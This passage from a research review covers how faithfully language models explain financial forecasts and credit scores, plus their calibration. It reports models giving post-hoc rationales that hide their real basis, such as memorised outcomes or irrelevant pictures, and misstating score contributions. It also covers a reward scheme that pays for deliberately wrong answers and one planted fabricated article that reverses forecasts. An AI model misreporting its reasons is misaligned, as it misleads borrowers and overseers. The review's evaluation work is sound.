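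When ranking stocks with only the date instruction, the model did well above chance, but adding supervision removed half of that advantage. On 100 US Supreme Court cases, where most of the useful evidence predates the ruling, supervision made almost no difference to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the model's apparent skill with stocks came from knowing about the pandemic. This is likely, but supervision also makes the model discard its first argument and write another, which could itself lower the score.

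One of the rankings included Moderna, which later made a COVID-19 vaccine. With only the date instruction, Qwen3.5-35B ranked all five companies correctly, and its rationale cited the vaccine and the rise in Moderna's share price in early 2020. TimeSPEC reduced the leaked share from 55.7% to zero. Moderna still ranked first, but the new rationale cited its recovery in 2019 instead.

Zhang and colleagues regard the second ranking as what an analyst could legitimately have inferred at the time. That may be true of the argument, but the model still had information about the vaccine, and the prompt still named Moderna. The model may have ranked the company first based on the outcome and then generated an acceptable reason. If so, evidence from the right period would support the rationale, but the rationale would not be faithful to the actual basis for the ranking.

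The leaked share cannot detect this, because the prompts for the stock re-runs also name the companies. Suppose the model has memorized that the retailer's stock rose, so the name alone moves its forecast of a rise from 50% to 80%, and the three claims then move it to 86%. The measure divides only the last 6 points among the claims. The 30 points from the name are in every re-run, including the one with no claims, so they cancel out.

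The re-runs, like the tests that damage a chain of thought, show only that a claim can influence a forecast. A persuasive claim could have a high Shapley value even if it did not influence the original forecast. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes text that represents a model's hidden computation from text that contributes to its answer.

A high leaked share is therefore good evidence that a rationale contains later information that could have driven the forecast, but a low share is weak evidence that the model did not use its memory. This is especially so since *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that models can use later knowledge without writing it down.

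### Preferences about companies

A company's name can influence a model even when the model has no particular outcome to remember. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a trading agent received no market data. It still traded from memory of the companies when it could see their real names, with a median return of −0.16%, but held only cash when the names were hidden.

In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) measured such preferences by giving models equally strong arguments on both sides. They chose 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 for five years, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the same number of arguments for buying and selling each one. Every argument for buying predicted a 5% rise, and every argument for selling predicted a 5% fall. Six other models then had to choose "buy" or "sell" ten times for each company, with the arguments in random order. The researchers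 ran the whole test three times.

The preference score is the number of "buy" answers minus the number of "sell" answers, divided by the total. It runs from −1 (always sell) to 1 (always buy), and a model without a preference would score about 0. The table shows the scores for technology companies, "consumer defensive" companies (sellers of everyday goods), and the largest and smallest quarters of the companies by market value.

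| Model | Technology | Everyday goods | Largest companies | Smallest companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.13 | −0.23 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

All six models preferred technology companies to sellers of everyday goods, and the largest companies to the smallest. GPT-4.1 came closest to neutral overall, but it still chose "buy" about 57% of the time for technology companies and 39% for sellers of everyday goods. For Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, a general tendency to choose "buy" mattered more than the differences between sectors.

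The models also favored contrarian arguments, that a recent price trend would reverse, over momentum arguments, that it would continue. Lee and colleagues set the two styles against each other, using each to argue for buying as often as for selling. All six models sided with the contrarian view more often, though the difference was marginal for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Suppose one of these models recommends buying a technology company's stock. Its rationale can quote arguments for buying, all of which a reviewer will find in the prompt. But the prompt also contained equally strong arguments for selling, so the quoted arguments cannot explain the choice by themselves.

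A preference is not necessarily a mistake. The models had to answer "buy" or "sell", so when the arguments were balanced, something else had to determine the answer. Leaning towards "buy" is reasonable because shares tend to rise over time, and companies that stay in a major index for five years have usually done well.

A model's preference for a company is harder to defend when it outweighs the evidence. Lee and colleagues took the companies each model favoured most and added arguments against that preference. When the models were given only opposing arguments, they nearly always changed their answer. When they were given a mixture, they changed it much less often, even though most of the arguments opposed their preference. In a separate test, the researchers used equal numbers of supporting and opposing arguments, but paired the opposing ones with a predicted move of 15% and the supporting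 ones with 5%. Most models still changed their answer less than 60% of the time. The models with the strongest preferences generally changed their answers least often.

Lee and colleagues attribute the preferences to popularity, since large companies and technology companies appear more often in training text, but they did not test this by changing the training text. Research cited by Kong and colleagues suggests that familiarity is not the whole explanation. Models trained in the United States made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese companies, apparently because of differences in the training data.

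Lee and colleagues warn that their method works less well on reasoning models, which can detect that the evidence is unbalanced. The arguments were also artificial, since each reduced a company's prospects to a single percentage.

### Irrelevant context

Other material in a prompt can influence a model too. *Fin-Bias* (2026) tested models on long analyst reports and found that they agreed with the analyst's rating significantly more often when the report included it. Following a real analyst's rating may be sensible, since it is at least some evidence about a share, but the tests also used fake opinions.

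In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) used pictures that carried no information about the investment. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A "good" stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a "bad" one had a 25% chance. The models were not told whether the stock was good or bad, but could learn from the payoffs over six rounds. Each model played 100 of these games.

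At the start of each round, the model saw a picture and described the memories it brought to mind. The instructions said that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. The model then answered "stock" or "bond", saw what the stock had paid, and estimated the probability that the stock was good. Ten people had rated each of the 691 pictures from −2 (most negative) to 2 (most positive).

If the stock is good with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars. This exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8, so to maximize the expected payoff, a model should have chosen the stock only then.

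More positive pictures led the models to choose the stock more often. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups by rating, and each step up raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. The headline figure of 16.8 points is ten times this, but the lowest and highest groups are nine steps apart, so the difference between them is about 15 points. The models' stated probabilities stayed near 50% for every group and close to the mathematically correct values.

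In one round, a picture of a joyful man in front of a pile of money led a model to recall Apple's strong share performance, and it chose the stock. In another, a picture of the basketball players Michael Jordan and LeBron James crying led a model to recall a lost championship, and it chose the bond. The models wrote no rationales, but one that cited only a model's estimate of the odds would have left out the picture, even if the estimate was accurate.

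The order of the questions may explain part of this result. The models chose an investment soon after seeing the picture, but estimated the probability only after they had also seen the stock's payoff. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the picture, the picture had a small but statistically significant effect on the estimate. The pictures therefore affected the models' beliefs too, though much less than their choices.

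The pictures also do not explain every choice that contradicted the stated odds. Models often chose the stock when their own estimate was below 0.8, and still did so when Zheng removed the pictures or told them to use only their estimate. The pictures had a weaker effect on the GPT-5 models.

Much of the effect seems to have come from the models' own words. When the same picture prompted a more positive memory, the model was more likely to choose the stock. Its description of the memory was still in the conversation when it chose, so that description was part of the text from which the model calculated its answer.

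Training on irrelevant text can have a similar effect. Zheng gave four copies of GPT-4o-mini extra training, each on a different kind of invented text: positive financial news, negative financial news, positive restaurant reviews or negative restaurant reviews. In a version of the experiment that used text instead of pictures, the copy trained on positive news chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for the copy trained on negative news. The restaurant reviews had a smaller effect, with 51% for the positive reviews and 42% for the negative ones.

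Zheng then had the copies score the same real 2024 headlines about S&P 500 companies, with 1 for good news, 0 for uncertain and −1 for bad. The copy trained on positive financial news averaged 0.20, and the one trained on negative financial news averaged −0.41. The copies disagreed more about ambiguous headlines than about those with precise numbers.

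## Can a model correctly explain a credit or risk score?

A credit score's inputs form a short table, with entries such as income, loan amount and past defaults, so researchers can measure how much each input moved the score and check whether the explanation matches. This is harder for forecasts based on news stories or pictures, because nobody can list every detail that might affect the forecast.

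Sometimes a language model produces a credit or risk score itself, such as a 30% chance of default, and then explains it. In other systems, a conventional statistical model produces the score, another program calculates how much each input contributed, and the language model puts those numbers into words for a loan officer or an applicant. Describing another system's score should be much easier, because the model only has to report numbers from its prompt, not what drove its own calculations.

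### How SHAP divides up a score

Most of this research measures contributions with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It applies Shapley values to the inputs of a score instead of the claims in a rationale. The result is a sum,

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_m

where f(x) is the score for borrower x, φ₀ is the average score, and each other term is the amount by which one of the m inputs raised or lowered this borrower's score.

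Suppose the retailer applies for a loan. The bank's scoring model gives the average applicant a 20% chance of default and the retailer 26%. High inventories might add 9 percentage points and existing debt 4, while revenue growth subtracts 5 and unchanged guidance 2. These add up to the 6-point difference.

A scoring model usually can't run with an input missing, so SHAP simulates removing one by replacing it with values from other borrowers and averaging the resulting scores. The explanation therefore depends on which borrowers are used. Revenue growth of 4% may count in a retailer's favour when the comparison is with struggling shops, and against it when the comparison is with fast-growing ones.

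An explanation can name the wrong inputs, rank them in the wrong order, or misstate whether they raised or lowered the score. The last error may be the worst for an applicant, who could try to change something that was already helping.

### Models explaining their own scores

AlMarri and colleagues suspected that small models judge financial measures by their names, and tested four open models on three tasks. Without worked examples, the models estimated the chance that a Polish company would go bankrupt within a year, that a borrower would repay a loan, and that a finance worker in Hong Kong would let a licence expire.

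For each numerical input, the researchers measured the correlation between its values and its SHAP values across 250 cases. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as a positive effect, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the input's name and asked which of the three applied. Random guessing would match SHAP a third of the time.

| Model | Agreement with SHAP | Agreement when asked for a reason |
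|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

These averages give the three tasks equal weight, although the tasks have 20, 12 and 15 inputs. When the models were asked for a reason, Gemma-2-9B matched SHAP on 27 of the 47 inputs, well above the 16 or so expected from guessing. Llama-3.2-3B matched on 21, which could be luck, and the other two did about as well as guessing. Asking for a reason raised the four models' combined total from 69 to 78 matches out of 188.

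The ambiguity of a "positive" effect on bankruptcy probably explains some of the disagreement. In the loan task, the predicted outcome is repayment, so both readings of the word give the same answer. Average agreement on that task was 52% when the models had to give a reason, compared with 36% for bankruptcy and 40% for licences. But Qwen-2.5-7B matched SHAP on only 3 of the 12 loan inputs, so the ambiguity can't explain all of the disagreement.

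The bigger limit is that the question was about an input's general effect, while a bank that refuses the retailer credit has to say what counted against that retailer. A model could know that debt usually raises risk and still misreport what drove the score it gave the retailer.

The models were also small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and poor at the tasks. Their chance of scoring a company that went bankrupt as riskier than one that didn't was only 52% to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. On licences, two of the models did worse than guessing. When scores are this close to random guessing, a model may have little consistent behaviour to describe.

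An earlier study by the same researchers found more agreement, but on a different question. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) compared which inputs mattered most to three small language models and to LightGBM, a conventional model that they trained on past loans from the American lender LendingClub. The table shows the average size of the SHAP values for five inputs.

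| Input | LightGBM | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Length of loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

All four models relied on the lender's own rating of the loan and on the borrower's income. The rating appears in two columns, grade and sub-grade, and a sub-grade such as B3 already contains the grade B. LightGBM took most of this information from one column and the language models took it from the other, which is why the table seems to show a large disagreement.

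The language models and LightGBM differed more seriously on interest rates. All three language models treated a high rate as a bad sign, as most people would, but in LightGBM a higher rate raised the predicted chance of repayment. Lenders usually charge higher rates for worse grades, so once LightGBM has accounted for the grade, the rate's remaining effect may be in the opposite direction. A language model guessing why LightGBM rejected an applicant would probably wrongly cite a high interest rate.

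The LendingClub study compared the language models' explanations of how they used two inputs, sub-grade and debt-to-income ratio, with SHAP results. Five of the six explanations matched. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, which said that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, although its scores for heavily indebted borrowers tended to move the other way. Six comparisons are too few to estimate an error rate.

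### Describing another system's score

A language model can copy a list of contributions almost perfectly. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two conventional models on LendingClub loans and ranked the 24 inputs for each of 500 borrowers. They gave the rankings to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and told them to repeat the names in order. The 3,000 outputs contained one error, in which "Past 2 Years" became "Past 2 Months".

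The task was very easy, and the prompt forbade any explanation, so the models could not misstate the direction of an input's effect or invent a cause. In a harder version, Geng and colleagues withheld the ranking. They gave the models the borrower's details and the predicted chance of default, and asked for the four inputs that mattered most. Random picks from the 24 inputs would be right 17% of the time on average. The six pairings of language model and scoring model averaged between 6% and 23%, and three did worse than random. Two solved examples raised the averages to between 18% and 52%.

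Geng and colleagues suggest that the models relied on general ideas about credit. These ideas can be sensible and still not match what a particular scoring model does, as with the interest rates. So a language model that doesn't receive the contributions is a poor source for them.

Explaining a prediction in a paragraph is harder for a language model than copying a list of inputs. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) had four models explain SHAP tables about football matches, German credit applicants and students in about ten sentences each. Each table contained the four most important inputs. GPT-4o then extracted the direction and rank each paragraph gave to each input, so a program could compare them with the table.

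The models' paragraphs did about as well as those by human writers on direction and slightly worse on rank. The models got the direction right in 96% to nearly 100% of cases, compared with about 97% for people, and the rank right in 82% to 91%, compared with 94% to 97%. With a shorter prompt that gave less guidance, the models got only 77% to 92% of directions right.

The researchers then reversed the order and the direction of the contributions in each table. The models should have described the altered tables, but they gave 15% to 31% of the inputs their original direction. This happened most often with a student's past failures, which the altered tables showed as an advantage. The models seem to have replaced odd directions with more believable ones.

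Few real tables are this strange, but conventional scoring models do produce some counterintuitive contributions. Written descriptions may be most likely to get these wrong, and readers are unlikely to notice because the wrong description sounds more reasonable than the correct one.

### A loan application with the reasons reversed

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) describe a case that went wrong in several ways. They trained a scoring system on 32,581 loan applications and calculated each input's contribution by combining SHAP with a second method. They gave the four largest contributions to Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, and asked for a short explanation.

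The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system estimated a 94% chance of default. The obvious reason is the size of the loan, which equals a full year's income, and this also contributed by far the most to the estimate.

| Input | Contribution to risk | Phi-2's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raised it (+0.330) | Left out |
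| Renting a home | Raised it | Raised it |
| Business venture | Lowered it (−0.072) | Raised it |
| Income | Lowered it (−0.057) | Raised it |
| Age | Lowered it (−0.009) | Raised it |

Pratama and Tseng propose three checks on such a text:

- Membership: every input in the text must be on the list that the model received. Age was not on it, although the prompt gave the applicant's age elsewhere.
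- Direction: the text must say correctly whether each input raised or lowered the risk. It was wrong about three of the four inputs it named.
- Coverage: the text must mention the largest contribution. It never mentioned the loan amount.

The explanation failed all three. It also called the venture "a unique factor that sets this case apart", and a loan officer without the figures might well have believed it.

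The prompt stated whether each listed input increased or decreased the risk, so missing information can't explain the errors. Pratama and Tseng blame the model's reliance on general beliefs about credit, such as that ventures are speculative and young borrowers are risky. This could explain the error about the venture and perhaps the one about age, but not the one about income, since a good income is usually thought to make a borrower safer. The prompt also stated that the risk was high, so Phi-2 may have treated every factor it mentioned as a reason for that conclusion, much as a model that has already written "buy" goes on to give reasons for buying. One case isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

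One case also cannot give a failure rate, as Pratama and Tseng stress. Phi-2 chose the most likely token at every step, so the same prompt should reproduce the error, but that doesn't show whether the model would make errors for other applicants. Phi-2 is also very small by current standards. The larger models that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested rarely reversed a direction when the table was genuine.

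Pratama and Tseng point out that the checks require few resources and recommend using a fixed template whenever a text fails. The comparison is simple, but a person or program must first identify the inputs named in a paragraph and the claims made about them. This seems feasible, since the GPT-4o extractor flagged all 60 paragraphs based on scrambled tables and wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct ones.

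An explanation can pass all three checks and still mislead. For example, it could name the loan amount, state the direction of its effect correctly, and then add that the applicant's business is likely to fail, which is not in the data.

### Doing the calculations first

Some explanations require the model to work something out, such as whether an input has become more important over time. In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether doing this work in advance helps. Their scoring system predicts next month's share returns from 30 measures of price, risk and trading. For each month, they used SHAP to calculate how much the system relied on each measure overall.

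In the simplest version, the language model received six months of these figures and had to find the patterns itself. In the second, a program had already calculated each measure's change and whether its trend was up or down. The third also listed which measures had overtaken others in importance during the period. The last added similar periods from the past and what shares did afterwards.

The model had to return prose and a list of structured claims, each with a subject, a relation, a value and a reference to the evidence. A program compared the list with the correct values. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B.

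| Evidence in the prompt | All structured claims | Trends | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly figures only | 0.696 | 0.340 | 0.525 |
| With trends calculated | 0.903 | 0.990 | 0.573 |
| With comparisons as well | 0.996 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| With similar past periods as well | 0.989 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

Each calculation mainly improved claims of the same type. Claims about trends improved when the program supplied the trends, but claims about comparisons hardly changed until it supplied those too. Two smaller Qwen3 models also improved overall. Llama-3.1-8B got worse, but fewer than half of its outputs followed the required format, so Kim and colleagues leave it out of their direct comparisons.

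The score of 0.996 applies only to the structured claims. The program did not check the prose, which could contain an error that those claims do not. The improvement comes partly from turning a calculation into a copying task, which models were already good at. This is not a problem for a bank, which wants correct explanations and doesn't need the language model to do the arithmetic.

Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 assess the prose of 400 explanations from each of the last two versions. For each version, it identified the correct trend from the text alone in 399 of 400 cases. It rated the explanations about 4.9 out of 5 for staying within the evidence. However, they read more like lists than analysis, and it rated them only about 2 out of 5 for combining the evidence into an interpretation.

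Ten people with an interest in investing also rated two explanations from each of these two versions. The version with similar past periods averaged 3.62 out of 5, and the one without averaged 3.16. With so few ratings, the difference could be due to chance. Neither the people nor Claude saw explanations from the version with only monthly figures, so there is no direct evidence that the calculations improved the prose.

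If the readers' preference for past periods is real, it is a little worrying. When Kim and colleagues used those periods to estimate the next month's average share return, the typical error was 4.00 percentage points, compared with 4.04 for randomly chosen periods. The readers may have valued the comparisons for making the explanation more convincing rather than for any useful information they contained.

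### Where SHAP can mislead

All of these comparisons treat SHAP or a similar method as the correct answer. One problem with this is that SHAP can rank an important input low when another input already reflects it. In Pratama and Tseng's system, the interest rate ranked twelfth of 17 inputs and a previous default ranked sixteenth, although both were among the strongest predictors in a simpler model of the same loans. They attribute this to the lender's grade, which already reflects both. An explanation that followed the SHAP values exactly would be faithful to the scoring system, but it would not tell the applicant about the previous default, even if the default was the reason for the bad grade.

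When inputs overlap, swapping in values from other borrowers, as SHAP does, can also produce an applicant who could hardly exist, such as one with the best grade and the highest interest rate. The contributions then depend partly on how the system scores these unrealistic applicants. Pratama and Tseng cite research showing that a dishonest developer can exploit such cases to make SHAP produce misleading explanations.

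The direction of a contribution can also vary from one borrower to the next. Across 100 applicants, income pushed the score in its more common direction only 53% of the time, and loan amount 59%. SHAP measures each borrower against an average, so a system that always treats higher income as safer would give richer applicants a negative contribution and poorer ones a positive one. Such a system should produce a split near 50%, although Pratama and Tseng treat the income figure as a sign of instability. Because the direction varies, a general statement about income cannot replace an explanation of the individual case.

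Nearly identical applicants provide better evidence of instability. When Pratama and Tseng changed the inputs very slightly, the predicted chance of default moved by an average of 7.8 percentage points, and once by 33. If a tiny change can move the score this much, it may also change how much each input contributes to the score, so two similar applicants could receive different reasons.

Other methods can give different answers too. LIME, the second method in Pratama and Tseng's system, slightly alters a borrower's details many times and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. Eight of its top ten inputs were also in SHAP's top ten, but two random lists of ten from 17 inputs would share about six. LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Phi-2 received the average of the two methods' contributions for each input. Age's contribution, −0.009,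 is so close to zero that a different method could easily have reversed its sign. The loan amount's contribution was almost three times as large as the next largest, so its omission is much harder to excuse.

SHAP values for a language model are also rough estimates, because each one requires many runs of the model. AlMarri and colleagues used four random orders of the inputs for each case, out of about 50 billion billion possible orders for the loan data. Even four orders took about 440 runs per borrower. Some of the disagreement between their models' explanations and SHAP may therefore come from errors in the SHAP values.

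### Explanations from inside the model

SHAP measures how a model's outputs change when its inputs are changed. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. These mix many concepts together in a few thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that converts these activations into a much larger set of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given text. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as inflation or debt.

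In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), Chen, Didisheim and colleagues used this method to compare Gemma-2-9B's stated reasons with its internal features. The model read Wall Street Journal articles and predicted whether each would raise or lower 14 economic measures, such as employment and interest rates. The researchers sorted 7,278 features into 46 economic topics and estimated each topic's influence from how active its features were and how sensitive the prediction was to them. In another prompt, they asked the model to name the relevant topics and give them weights totaling 100.

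The two sets of weights partly agreed. For 10 of the 14 measures, topics with more internal influence tended to receive more weight in the model's own account. The other four, including the three-month Treasury bill rate, showed no statistically significant relationship. This test is closer to a real explanation than asking about an input's general effect, because the model was given a particular article. But Chen and colleagues averaged the weights over all the articles, and the averages could agree even if the weights for individual articles did not.

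Chen and colleagues also changed the features directly. Asked about a housing crisis, the model predicted that the Treasury bill rate would rise because nervous investors would buy safe assets. This reasoning is backwards, because heavy buying raises the price of Treasury bills, which lowers the rate. When the researchers strengthened a feature linked to central banks' bond purchases, the model predicted a fall and explained that central banks cut rates in a crisis. The new rationale mentioned something close to what the researchers had changed, so it was at least partly faithful. However, the stronger feature may have directly influenced the rationale's wording as well as the prediction.

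*Sparse Reasoning Chains* describes a system that builds explanations from such features. It extracts concepts from a model's internal state as the model assesses risk, then has a language model turn them into a readable account with supporting evidence. The paper reports that in tests on earnings calls, these explanations were more faithful than the model's own and more coherent than the raw features. This addresses a weakness of self-explanation, because the explanations are built from the model's calculations. But a language model still has to turn the features into text, which Phi-2 did badly, so the finished text still needs checking against the features.

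An explanation based on a model's internal features at the moment of decision can also leave out a risk that affected its behaviour. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) tracked 24 risk-related features while a model processed documents containing a relevant risk and neutral documents. Where the risk appeared in the text, the features were about 60 times as active as in neutral documents of about 2,000 tokens, and about 30 times as active in much longer ones. When the model made its decision, the features no longer distinguished the two kinds of document, even at lengths where the risk did affect the model's behaviour.

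## Do models become less confident when the evidence is weak or contradictory?

A forecast should be more cautious when the evidence for it is weak or contradictory. The retailer's rise in inventories is ambiguous, so a careful analyst would recommend the shares with less conviction than if inventories had been flat.

A language model can express confidence through its wording ("demand is clearly strong"), a stated probability (a 90% chance that the shares will rise) or a large forecast (a rise of 6% rather than 0.5%). These signals can conflict, as when a model gives a 90% probability alongside a rationale full of "may" and "could". A trading program that reads only the probability will ignore that hedging.

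### Calibration and the Brier score

Stated probabilities are the easiest of these to check. A forecaster is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the shares it gives an 80% chance of rising do rise. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It penalises poor calibration, but it also rewards a forecaster for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

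| Stated chance of a rise | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28 |
| 60% for all ten | (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24 |
| 80% for five, of which four rise, and 40% for the other five, of which two rise | (4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.20 |

Saying 80% every time is overconfident by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the score. Saying 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between retailers. The forecaster in the last row is also calibrated, and scores better because its probabilities separate the shares. In 1973 Allan Murphy wrote this as

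Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

where resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes, and uncertainty depends only on the outcomes (here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). The last forecaster has a calibration error of 0 and a resolution of 0.04.

### How well calibrated are recent models?

Most recent tests use prediction markets or sport, with few questions about finance. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models for probabilities on 3,000 Polymarket questions, without giving them any news. On questions resolved after June 2025, four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes, would have scored about 0.216, so the models' forecasts were only a little better than this baseline. Only 14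 of these questions were about finance.

Three of the four Claude models had training data from after June 2025, which may have included some of the answers. The exception, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score, which suggests that any answers in the training data did not help the others much.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. Their average confidence was 74% to 82%, but they were right only 64% to 69% of the time. When their confidence was above 90%, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time.

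Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 had the largest calibration error. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, repeats this claim, but the evidence is poor. Nel's prompt asked for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", and added that a model with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once in 300 questions, so it was probably reporting confidence in its own answer, even when that answer was "no". Treating a confident "no" as a confident "yes" would make any forecaster look badly calibrated. This affects the averages above less, because they appear to measure confidence in whichever answer the model chose.

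*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, also found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average across a range of tasks. However, it found that reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates, contrary to Nel's conclusion.

Results from football are more favourable. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models' stated probabilities differed from their success rates by an average of 7 to 12 percentage points over 104 matches. With so few matches, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show a gap of roughly 8 points by chance. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in the probabilities. Models were also right more often when they were more confident, picking the correct result 49.8% of the time at their lowest confidence and 73.1% at their highest.

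Daily share moves give a model much less basis for confidence than football matches, many of which have a clear favourite. In *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026) gave two small open models news about Nasdaq-100 companies and measured their confidence in several ways. The models predicted the direction of the next session's move correctly 50.3% to 51.8% of the time, less than the 53.8% from always choosing the more common direction. Confident forecasts were hardly better than hesitant ones, with resolution at most 0.4% of the uncertainty in the outcomes. Asking the same question five times was no more informative, because all five answers agreed 96% to 98% of the time.

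Singh and Rezaeimanesh also show why good calibration may not help an investor choose between forecasts. One confidence measure, taken from the probabilities the models gave to "up" and "down", averaged 97% to 98%. A single adjustment cut its calibration error from about 0.47 to between 0.03 and 0.04 but kept the forecasts in the same order, so an investor who acted on the most confident tenth would have made the same trades with or without it.

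The adjustment matters more when confidence determines the size of a trade. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, this is often the case for trading agents. In another test, Singh and Rezaeimanesh sized trades by the stated confidence of nine models, and one model's portfolio had 2.3 to 2.8 times its intended risk.

### Why training may reward confidence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because the usual tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting uncertainty. Developers choose data and training methods partly by these scores, so the incentive affects the finished model. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit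 for "I don't know".

They propose deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating this rule in the question. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2.

Stating the rule is not enough to make current models cautious. A 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions under rules equivalent to such penalties. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

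The same incentive exists in financial tests. The stock questions in TimeLitmus, for example, offered no way to decline. Such a test gives a model no credit for identifying evidence that is too weak to support a forecast.

Preference training may add to the problem. Developers ask people to compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that training passes this preference on to the model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites research by Leng and colleagues and by He and colleagues in which preference training often increased models' stated overconfidence.

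Kalai and colleagues reprint a consistent result from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The comparison is direct, but it covers only one old model and does not isolate which part of the training made calibration worse.

Rewarding calibration directly can encourage a model to give wrong answers deliberately, because a model that gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence in it is perfectly calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that some reward schemes encourage this on practical datasets, and works out the conditions under which a scheme also rewards accuracy.

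### What one invented article does to a forecast

Changing the evidence tests more directly whether confidence depends on it. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie placed a single invented news article among the passages that a model read before forecasting a share's return. The article reversed 82% of the forecasts that opposed it, compared with 17% when they ran the model again without it. Across five models from different companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, the article reversed between 75% and 97% of opposing forecasts.

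An invented article changed the decision (up, down or no call) in 64% of runs, compared with 22% for a real article in the same position. Some of this difference is reasonable, because each invented article reported an event directly relevant to the question, and a forecaster who believed the event was real should have responded to it.

The models' rationales seldom questioned whether the invented event was real. When a system searched for news once and then forecast, 95% of rationales gave the event as the reason for the forecast, and only about 6% questioned it. Another model classified the rationales, and one of the researchers checked a sample.

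When the models were shown each passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated, they flagged 98% of the invented passages but also 46% of the genuine ones. Each set contained one invented passage and four genuine ones, so about two thirds of the flagged passages were real news. A model cannot use its training to check whether something happened after that training ended. But when the prompt said that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. So they could rank the passages by how suspicious they looked, even though they could not verify any of them.

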